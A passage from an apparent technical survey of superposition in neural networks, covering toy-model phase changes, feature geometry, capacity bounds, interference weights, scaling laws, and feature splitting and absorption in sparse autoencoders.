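If the model stores them as opposites, with W = [1, −1] and no bias, it outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for the first feature and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for the second. Both outputs are correct if at most one feature is active. If the values are 0.9 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is too low by 0.4. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two such random numbers exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t), and the average of its square is

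∫₀¹ 2t²(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

Both features are active with probability p², and each then contributes an average squared error of 1/6. The total cost is p²/3.

The model can instead keep the first feature and drop the second, with W = [1, 0]. The first output is then always right. For the second, the model can use its bias to output a constant, and the best constant is the feature's mean, p/2. The loss is then the feature's variance, which is its mean square, p/3, minus its squared mean: p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

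Storing two features in opposite directions gives a lower loss than dropping one when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4. Dividing by p and rearranging gives 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, dropping a feature gives about nine times the loss of storing both.

At p = 4/7 the two arrangements have the same loss, about 0.109. The loss from storing the features as opposites is rising there with a slope of 0.38, while the loss from dropping a feature has a slope of only 0.05. Because the slopes differ, the curves cross, and the second feature's weight in the lower-loss arrangement jumps from −1 to 0, which physicists call a first-order phase change.

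The threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the same calculation gives a threshold of p = 0.16. Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram of these regions, with the second feature's importance on one axis and sparsity on the other. They also trained ten models at each point, discarded the worst, and got a similar diagram from the rest.

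The exact value of 4/7 is specific to this setup. For the on-or-off features that Shi and colleagues consider, storing the features in opposite directions works better than dropping one when p is below 1/2 if the model outputs zero for the dropped feature, or below 1/3 if it outputs the mean. The jump also arises partly because the comparison includes only a few round-numbered choices of W. In a comment published with the toy-model paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without a bias and found that the best weights sometimes change gradually from one arrangement towards another, which explains a blurry patch in the diagram of trained models.

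McGrath also found an arrangement that the original paper had missed. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are W = [0.71, 0.71], and the model outputs the average of the two features as its estimate of each. This arrangement uses no bias, and its loss, p/3 − p²/4, equals the loss from dropping one feature and guessing its mean. The switch between this arrangement and the one where the features point in opposite directions does appear to be a jump.

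### Pentagons and other shapes

To see what happens with many features, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets with the formula

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

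As features became sparser and the layer stored more of them, D clustered at a few fractions rather than falling smoothly. It stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, and had other plateaus at 3/4, 2/3, 2/5 and 3/8. Each fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features in a particular shape. Four features can form a tetrahedron in three dimensions (3/4), three can form a triangle in a plane (2/3), and five can form a pentagon in a plane (2/5). Eight features can form a square antiprism in three dimensions (3/8), which resembles a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

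In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If one feature has a value of 1, its two neighbours read cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the other two features read cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves both readings of 0.31. The feature's share of a dimension is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5.

A negative bias can remove the remaining interference, but it also makes weaker features read too low. If the model multiplies every reading by 1.45 and then subtracts 0.45, the neighbours' readings fall to zero and the active feature still reads 1. But a feature with a value of 0.5 reads only 0.28. Trained models balance these two errors with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer vectors.

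Triangles don't have this problem, because all their interference is negative, but they work less well when several features are active. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this by storing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with a red value of 1/3 and no green or blue gets the same vector as a salmon pink with values of 1, 2/3 and 2/3, so no decoder can tell them apart from the vector alone. Limiting colours to at most two of the three primaries removes the ambiguity, but it excludes colours such as salmon pink.

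The 30-dimensional models arranged their features in many small shapes rather than one large one. These shapes lie in subspaces at right angles to each other, so features in different shapes don't interfere. For the same reason, five features in three dimensions tend to form a triangle and a separate opposite pair. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2, instead of all five getting 3/5.

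The shapes change when the toy features differ from one another, as real features do. When one feature in a pentagon becomes rarer, the others move towards it. If it becomes rare enough, the model drops it and the other four abruptly form two opposite pairs. Training tends to place features that occur together at right angles to each other, and features that rarely occur together in opposite directions. This agrees with the earlier guess that InceptionV1 could mix cars with dogs because they seldom appear in the same picture.

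Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They were much less sure about the geometry, and wrote that some of it seemed "too elegant to be true" and was quite likely to be at least partly a quirk of the toy model. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the phase diagrams, but found that they looked quite different with other activation functions.

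Later work on larger toy models also suggests that the shapes aren't essential. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of model with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. When the model was narrow, it stored some features and dropped the rest, even though all were equally important and common. As the model got wider, the share it stored rose continuously to 100 per cent. They predicted both this share and the loss well by treating interference as random noise, without using shapes such as pentagons or tetrahedra.

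### How many features fit

Mathematicians had already studied a similar problem called compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums when most of the numbers are zero. Suppose that at most k of m features are active at once. Work from 2006 implies that a constant times k·log(m/k) dimensions is enough to recover every such list of feature values exactly. The recovery procedure picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum, out of all the lists that could have produced the activation. This takes much more computation than a single layer of a network can do.

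Garg and colleagues distinguish storing features linearly from reading them linearly, and ask how many dimensions are needed if a fixed linear probe has to read each feature. They prove that when k of m features are active, on the order of k²·log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed with linear probes, compared with roughly doubling them with the nonlinear procedure. Giving each probe a bias and a ReLU doesn't help much. For features that are either on or off, the same lower bound applies even if the probe only has to decide whether the feature is on.

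The proof that order k²·log m is enough uses random directions. Make each feature's vector from d entries, each of which is +1/√d or −1/√d at random. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, and the probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs of features. If d is greater than 4·ln m/μ², the expected number of pairs that exceed μ is below 1, so some choice of vectors has no such pair. With k features active, the interference in any reading is then less than kμ. To keep it below a tolerance ε, set μ = ε/k, which gives

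d ≈ 4k²·ln m/ε².

For fixed k and ε, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the constants matter at realistic sizes. With a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 5,500 dimensions if 5 features are active and 88,000 if 20 are. The residual streams of today's models have fewer than 88,000 dimensions, though a less crude argument might show that fewer are enough.

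To prove that nearly k² dimensions are necessary, Garg and colleagues construct a matrix with a row for each probe and a column for each feature, where each entry is the dot product of that probe and that feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each probe has to detect its own feature. The matrix has rank at most d because all the vectors are d-dimensional. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a matrix with large diagonal entries and very small ones elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, even a modest selection of features (about one in every 4k + 1) must include a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

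Every group of features of a certain size contains an interfering pair, so by Turán's theorem from graph theory, there must be many interfering pairs in total. At least one probe must therefore pick up a signal larger than ε/k in magnitude from each of 2k other features. At least k of these signals have the same sign. If those k features are on and the probe's own feature is off, the probe should read zero, but its reading is off by more than ε. This contradicts the assumption that every reading is accurate.

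### From the theorem to trained networks

The lower bound applies to probes that must work for every combination of k features, including combinations that never occur in practice. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show how much this requirement limits the toy model's readout, which has a single ReLU step, when features are either on or off. If the readout must identify the active features in every combination, it can handle on the order of √d active features at once, which agrees with the quadratic bound. If features are active at random and the readout may fail on rare combinations, it can handle on the order of d/log m. Quadrupling the width then roughly quadruples this number instead of doubling it.

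Training minimises average loss, so the random case is probably the better guide to what networks do. The toy models of Guo and colleagues support this. They began to store every feature at a width that grew roughly as k·log(m/k), where k is the average number of active features, even though they also decoded with only a single ReLU step.

The exponential growth also depends on holding k, the number of active features, fixed. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature is active on a fixed share p of inputs, k rises as features are added. Under the compressed-sensing bound, the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Leaving out constants, the bound allows about 1/(p·ln(1/p)) features per dimension, or roughly 145 if each feature is active on one input in a thousand.

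The capacity results prove only that a layer has room for a suitable arrangement of directions if few features are active at once. Training may not find such an arrangement, and the features of real text may not be sparse enough. The network also may not be able to use every feature it has room for. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer provides only one probe per neuron, so it can't read out an exponential number of features one by one.

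### Computing in superposition

A network may also be able to compute with its features without first giving each one its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues tested this with absolute values. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. A 40-neuron network trained on 100 sparse features shared neurons between features and still produced useful approximations.

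Computing features takes more dimensions than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no functions, a network of width d can compute at most about d²/log d of them, whereas a layer of that width can store exponentially many of their answers. The number of dimensions needed also depends on how errors are counted. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Ball and the Box* that keeping the average number of errors near zero can take more dimensions than making all the outputs correct on almost every input, because errors come in bursts. If one input in a thousand causes 5,000 errors, the average is 5 per input, although 99.9 per cent of inputs cause none.

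Convincing examples of trained networks that compute in superposition are rare. One well-known network with 50 neurons seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. It outperformed a simple network that computed 50 of the functions and ignored the rest, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced this advantage to a design accident that mixed other inputs into the target outputs. Without that mixing, the 50-neuron network did no better than the simple one.

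Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, got a better result by training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. With squares, an error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5, but with fourth powers it adds as much as sixteen, so the loss penalizes ignoring half of the functions more heavily. The new network appears to compute all 100. It encodes each feature in its own small set of neurons, which overlaps with the sets for other features, and the output weights approximately undo this encoding.

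## Whether superposition describes trained language models

To show superposition in a layer, one has to count its features and find that they outnumber its dimensions. This is easy in a toy model, but nobody has an independent list of a language model's features.

The number of entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't show how many features a model represents, because researchers choose that number. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the same layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Roughly 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

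GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so the tokens' vectors can't all be perpendicular. This follows from the sizes of the matrices, and the vectors are easy to tell apart because only one token occupies each position. The superposition hypothesis is more interesting for features such as sarcasm or French text, because several of these can be active at once.

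### Polysemantic neurons

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain neurons like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic. A layer with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but a layer without superposition might have them too.

Features may not line up with neurons even without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, yet each feature changes the value of both neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that this can happen even when the neurons form a privileged basis.

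Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on small models with at least as many neurons as features. Random initial weights can favour the same neuron for two features, and regularisation or noise during training can keep them there. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused.

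Some apparent meanings may be illusory. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the examples that most strongly activated random directions, and found coherent patterns about as often as they did for trained neurons. A neuron that seems to have three meanings is therefore weak evidence of superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) explains polysemantic neurons by competition for limited space, but acknowledges other causes. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

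Probes restricted to a few neurons provide somewhat better evidence. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes for more than 100 properties in the Pythia models. In early layers, they found single neurons that responded to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three neurons distinguished one compound almost perfectly from other combinations of its tokens. We would expect this of a feature in superposition if the phrases that activate one of the three neurons rarely activate the other two.

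But each neuron might instead detect a simpler property, and all three properties might occur together in the compound. Gurnee and colleagues didn't try to show that the layer had more features than neurons. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as French text. Removing one French neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

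### Real word statistics

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026) avoided the counting problem by training a toy model on real text. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the". For each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, they made a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which of these words appeared. They then trained a network with the same structure as the original toy model to compress and reconstruct each list.

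The features are the words, so we can count them. With 800 dimensions, the network stored 4,595 words, or almost six per dimension. The team counted a word as stored if a decoder could explain at least half of its variance, which is a lenient standard.

In most of the original toy experiments, features occurred independently, so interference was only noise. But when two words tend to appear together, a positive overlap between their directions adds useful evidence to the readout of each. This changes which arrangements of directions work well.

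Suppose "Lennon" and "McCartney" always appear together, and the network stores both in one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. When both are present, each word's reading is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, with half coming from the other word. When both are absent, both readings are zero. The reconstruction is perfect even though the two directions are identical. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 if the network stored the words separately at full strength, so weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, favours the shared dimension.

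The trained network did something similar. It reconstructed almost nothing from the word "Beatles" alone, but in real passages it explained more than half of the word's variance. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles". When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

Related words also formed clusters, especially when the network had few dimensions or used weight decay. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. A linear decoder recovered 98 per cent of the months' variance. But in the network with 800 dimensions, only the 522 most common words passed the linear test. The other 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder, so most of the stored words still relied on nonlinear filtering, as in the original account.

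Some of this geometry resembles that of language models, including the circle of months that Engels and colleagues found, but the shape alone doesn't prove superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to judge the relative positions of 1,000 American cities. Its representations formed a map because it had learned the cities' coordinates, although no pair of cities appeared more than once in the data. Networks trained on modular addition form circles for a similar reason. Distinguishing such cases from superposition requires checking whether the arrangement reflects which features occur together.

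In Lakatos's terms, this work drops the auxiliary assumption that features are independent and keeps the core claim that they share dimensions. The revised account explains clusters and circles, which the original did not, but researchers had already seen both in language models, so neither counts as a risky prediction.

The network also only had to store words, whereas a language model has to compute with its features. A commenter on the forum post *alternative models of superposition* objected to a toy model whose loss ignored inactive features, because networks also need to avoid reading absent features as present. This objection doesn't apply to Prieto and colleagues' model, whose loss covers all 10,000 words, but that model still has no later layers that use what it stores.

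### Interference weights

If features share dimensions, the connections between them must share dimensions too. In the toy model's pentagon, for example, the connections between neighbouring features have no use and exist only because five directions have to fit into a plane. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

In a language model, virtual weights connect thousands of features to thousands of output tokens through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so training can't adjust each weight separately. Strengthening a useful connection also changes others. Many of the virtual weights should therefore be useless or harmful.

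Olah, Turner and Conerly considered two ways to identify an interference weight: compare each virtual weight with the value it would have if training could set it directly, or remove the weight and check whether the loss rises. They also trained two toy models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2023 when they compared two one-layer language models. These results were suggestive, but Olah, Turner and Conerly described their note as preliminary and asked readers to have low confidence in it.

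In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson then measured interference weights in a trained transformer. The model had one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the layer, plus a term for the remaining error. Multiplying out every connection between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores produced about 331 million virtual weights.

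For example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". On the direct path from the current token to the output, the largest weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Other paths usually override it, and its effect on the model's output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential weights from "IN".

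The team measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change if the weight were zero, and helpfulness is how much the loss would rise. Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 1 per cent. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

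This is good evidence that interference weights exist in a trained language model. The "utions" example is especially convincing because it connects two tokens, so it can't be the result of a bad autoencoder or transcoder. It is harder to tell how much of the effect comes from shared dimensions, because the model was still improving when training ended and more training might have removed some useless weights. Training a similar model with a residual stream as wide as its vocabulary would help separate the two causes.

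A more ambitious prediction has not yet succeeded. If a small network is a compressed version of a larger and sparser one, removing the interference should leave relatively few connections to interpret. But in a random sample of the virtual weights, 48 per cent were helpful on average. Keeping only 1 per cent of the weights, about as many as the original model had parameters, badly damaged performance. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the model would look sparser in other units. This is plausible, but it is the kind of auxiliary assumption Duhem described, and it needs its own test.

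### Adversarial examples and scaling laws

Superposition also has consequences that researchers can test without examining individual features. One is vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network. A carefully chosen change can activate many overlapping features a little, so that their interference adds up. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

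Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Stevinson and colleagues on small classifiers. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. The evidence from larger image models is mixed. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed more robust networks better, and interpreted this as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues used autoencoders to estimate the number of features, and found that this number can rise as networks become more robust.

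The most precise prediction is about scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model gets larger. The usual explanations start from the data. If some skills are much more common than others, and models learn the common ones first, the loss can follow a power law whose exponent depends on how common each skill is. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives an exponent from geometry instead.

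The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m. If a model stores many more features than it has dimensions and spreads their directions evenly, the error from interference should be proportional to 1/m. Doubling m, the width of the stream, would halve the part of the loss that depends on width, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.

Across four families of language models (OPT, Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia), the measured exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. With that exponent, doubling the width removes 47 per cent of the width-dependent loss, compared with 50 per cent for an exponent of 1. The team also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Both values are about two margins of error below 1. In a conference presentation of the work, a fit that also allowed for depth gave exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth.

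Meehl would give the theory credit for these near misses, since the exponent came from geometry and could have been far from the measured value. But the link between the geometry and the models is fairly loose. Liu, Liu and Gore treated tokens as the features and examined only the unembedding, so they didn't measure interference in the middle layers. The prediction also fails if feature frequencies are too unequal. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α and α is large enough, the exponent approaches 2(α − 1) instead of 1. Token frequencies have an α of about 1, which is in the range where the prediction holds, but nobody knows the frequencies of a model's internal features.

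An exponent of 1 is also not unique to superposition. In a follow-up, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀,

where τ measures training time, m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the loss that no model could avoid. They attribute the exponent of 1 for depth to averaging, because the errors of many similar layers partly cancel. Some kind of averaging across dimensions might produce the same exponent for width without superposition.

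Width and depth are also hard to separate, because larger models usually have more of both. Liu and Gore fitted three coefficients to the final losses of just six Pythia models, and acknowledge that the evidence is less conclusive for width than for training time. The Chinchilla models cover a wider range of shapes and fit the formula well. In the Farseer family, width is exactly proportional to depth, so its losses can't be used to separate the two effects.

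The formula also predicts the best shape for a model. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, so at a fixed size, a wider model has to be shallower. Minimising c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ then gives a constant ratio of width to depth, so the best depth grows as the cube root of the number of parameters. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models with 152 shapes and between 0.3 million and 50 million parameters. In their fit, the best depth grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.46, faster than the predicted 0.33. The formula is meant for large models, so this result doesn't refute it, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment at larger sizes.

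### Possible, demonstrated and inferred

The capacity theorems show that superposition is possible, and no measurement of a language model could refute them. Whether training produces superposition is an empirical question, and experiments have confirmed that it does in small networks with known features. The harmful weights in the one-layer transformer are evidence that it also does in a small language model.

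The claim that superposition is the main way large language models organise information is still an inference from the theorem, the small models, the approximate scaling exponent, and the usefulness of sparse autoencoders, which were designed with superposition in mind. There is little direct evidence from large models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference weights but had not measured their effect on the loss.

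Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition, and checking this would be a better test. These models use only some of their neurons for each token, so adding neurons that are rarely active takes little extra computation, and more features could have their own neurons. Many large language models now use this design, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction.

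## Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

Broad latents in a sparse autoencoder split into narrower ones when its dictionary grows, which complicates the common practice of treating latents as the model's features. Larger dictionaries may show those features in finer detail, or splitting may be a product of how autoencoders are trained.

### The autoencoder and its objective

Let x be an activation of the model under study. The autoencoder computes a number zᵢ for each latent i, then rebuilds the activation from these numbers:

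zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The vector eᵢ detects the latent, dᵢ is the direction it writes, and cᵢ and b are biases. The number of latents, n, is usually several times the number of dimensions in x. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ),

averaged over activations from a large amount of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The rest is the L1 penalty, which pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets how much it counts. The directions dᵢ must have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could double every dᵢ and halve every zᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues get the same effect by multiplying each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of dᵢ.

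The L1 penalty also makes active latents too weak, because shrinking any zᵢ lowers the penalty. Several later designs avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over a batch, which lets some activations use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size. All these designs favour using few latents at a time, but none checks whether a latent matches anything the model uses.

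### From one base64 latent to many

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) first described splitting in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on these neurons. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

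One of the three base64 latents responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third was puzzling until the team decoded the strings that activated it most and found readable text. The strings that most activated the other two did not decode to readable text. The digit latent also differed from the others in giving digits lower scores as the next token. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token that ends in a digit is rarely followed by another digit. These distinctions are real properties of the data that nobody had been looking for.

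Latents for common words also split. One latent in the smallest dictionary responded to "the" in mathematical prose and raised the scores of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Larger dictionaries had a version for machine learning, which raised the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra, which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Some latents merged as well as split when the dictionary grew, so they didn't form a neat tree.

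Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return "some idealized set of features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. On this view, features split as the dictionary grows because a larger dictionary represents the same set in finer detail.

### Why the objective causes splitting

The training objective can produce splitting even when the model has a general feature that the autoencoder should find. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions a and d, each of length 1, and a text about a dog has the activation a + d. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction sets both to 1, so the L1 penalty is 2 (leaving out the factor λ). A single merged latent with the direction (a + d)/√2 reconstructs the activation equally well with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. If the autoencoder has a fixed number of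 active latents instead of a penalty, merging frees one of them to represent something else.

A larger dictionary can hold more of these merged latents. Suppose the texts are about dogs, cats and horses equally often, and each species has its own perpendicular direction. If the dictionary has only one latent for these texts, its best direction lies mostly along a, and it leaves a third of the activation's squared length unexplained. We would probably label it "animal". With three latents, the autoencoder can merge "animal" with each species and reconstruct everything. With four, it could find the model's actual directions, but each text would activate two of them. The three merged latents still have the lower penalty, so "animal" disappears from the dictionary although the model represents it.

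The same pressure can merge features that are independent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to have a latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square".

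Some merged latents may still correspond to features the model uses. Bricken and colleagues point out that a model with separate features for "the" and for physics has to add their effects on the output scores, whereas a dedicated feature for "the" in physics lets it make sharper predictions about the next noun. They suspected that the L1 penalty favored such combinations too strongly, but also that the model really used some of them. The dictionary alone doesn't show whether a given combination comes from the penalty or from the model.

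### Absorption

If some texts mention animals without naming a species, the dictionary still needs a latent for "animal" alone. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that such a general latent often remains but does not activate on cases that a more specific latent represents. They call this feature absorption.

In the animal example, the "animal" latent can detect with a − d and write a, while the "dog" latent detects with d and writes a + d. On a text about animals in general, the activation is a, so the two latents output 1 and 0. On a text about a dog, the activation is a + d, so the "animal" latent's input is (a − d)·(a + d) = 1 − 1 = 0, and only the "dog" latent is active. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

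Chanin and colleagues prove that every step towards this arrangement lowers the training loss. If the "animal" latent detects with a − δd and the "dog" latent writes d + δa, the reconstruction is perfect for any δ between 0 and 1. The L1 penalty on a dog text is 2 − δ, which falls steadily from 2 to 1 as δ increases. The proof lets the written direction grow longer than 1, but if we correct for its length, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

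They also trained an autoencoder with four latents on activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the more specific feature was present. The latents for the other two features remained correct. Only the co-occurrence pattern had changed, so this is strong evidence that hierarchy causes absorption.

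The team looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Google's Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S. But it did not fire on "short", and a latent for that word fired instead. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the right letter. The effect disappeared when the team first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, so the latent had carried the information that the word starts with S.

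Chanin and colleagues examined hundreds of dictionaries and found absorption in every one, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes a case only if the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly replaces it. Not all splitting is harmful in this way. Another dictionary had separate latents for words starting with capital L and lower-case l, which are easy to find and use together. Absorption is worse because the general latent looks reliable until someone checks the cases it misses. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception, for example.

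### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent absorption by changing the objective. Their design, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries, each contained in the next. For Gemma-2-2B, the dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, and each had to reconstruct the activation on its own. The training loss adds up their reconstruction errors.

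Suppose "animal" is in the smallest dictionary and "dog" appears only in a larger one. If "animal" doesn't activate on dog texts, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing of a + d and its squared error is 2, compared with 1 if "animal" does activate. Absorption therefore adds more to the smallest dictionary's loss than it removes elsewhere, unless the pressure for sparsity is very strong.

With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka design had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70 per cent instead of 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

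This result counts against the microscope view, at least as a full explanation. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference in splitting must come from the objective. With Matryoshka training, though, researchers still have to choose the nested sizes, which affect which features count as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds that the method doesn't guarantee the same useful latents at different sparsity levels. *Tree SAE* (2026) still treats splitting, absorption and the merging of independent features as problems to solve.

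### Incomplete and divisible dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether any ordinary dictionary could provide canonical units, their term for a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, each twice the size of the last, from 768 latents to 98,304.

Their stitching method tests completeness by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and inserting the latent counts it twice. In that case, the team could remove the latent's counterparts from the smaller dictionary when inserting it. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity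 below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. This rule predicted fairly well whether inserting a latent would help.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. Adding them to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar directions in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries therefore miss features, as we would expect if a model has more features than a small dictionary has latents. The other 879 latents mostly represented information that the smaller dictionary already captured, usually with fewer latents active at a time. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, which suggested that they were combinations of them.

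To test for combinations, the team trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a large dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and a latent for rugby into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

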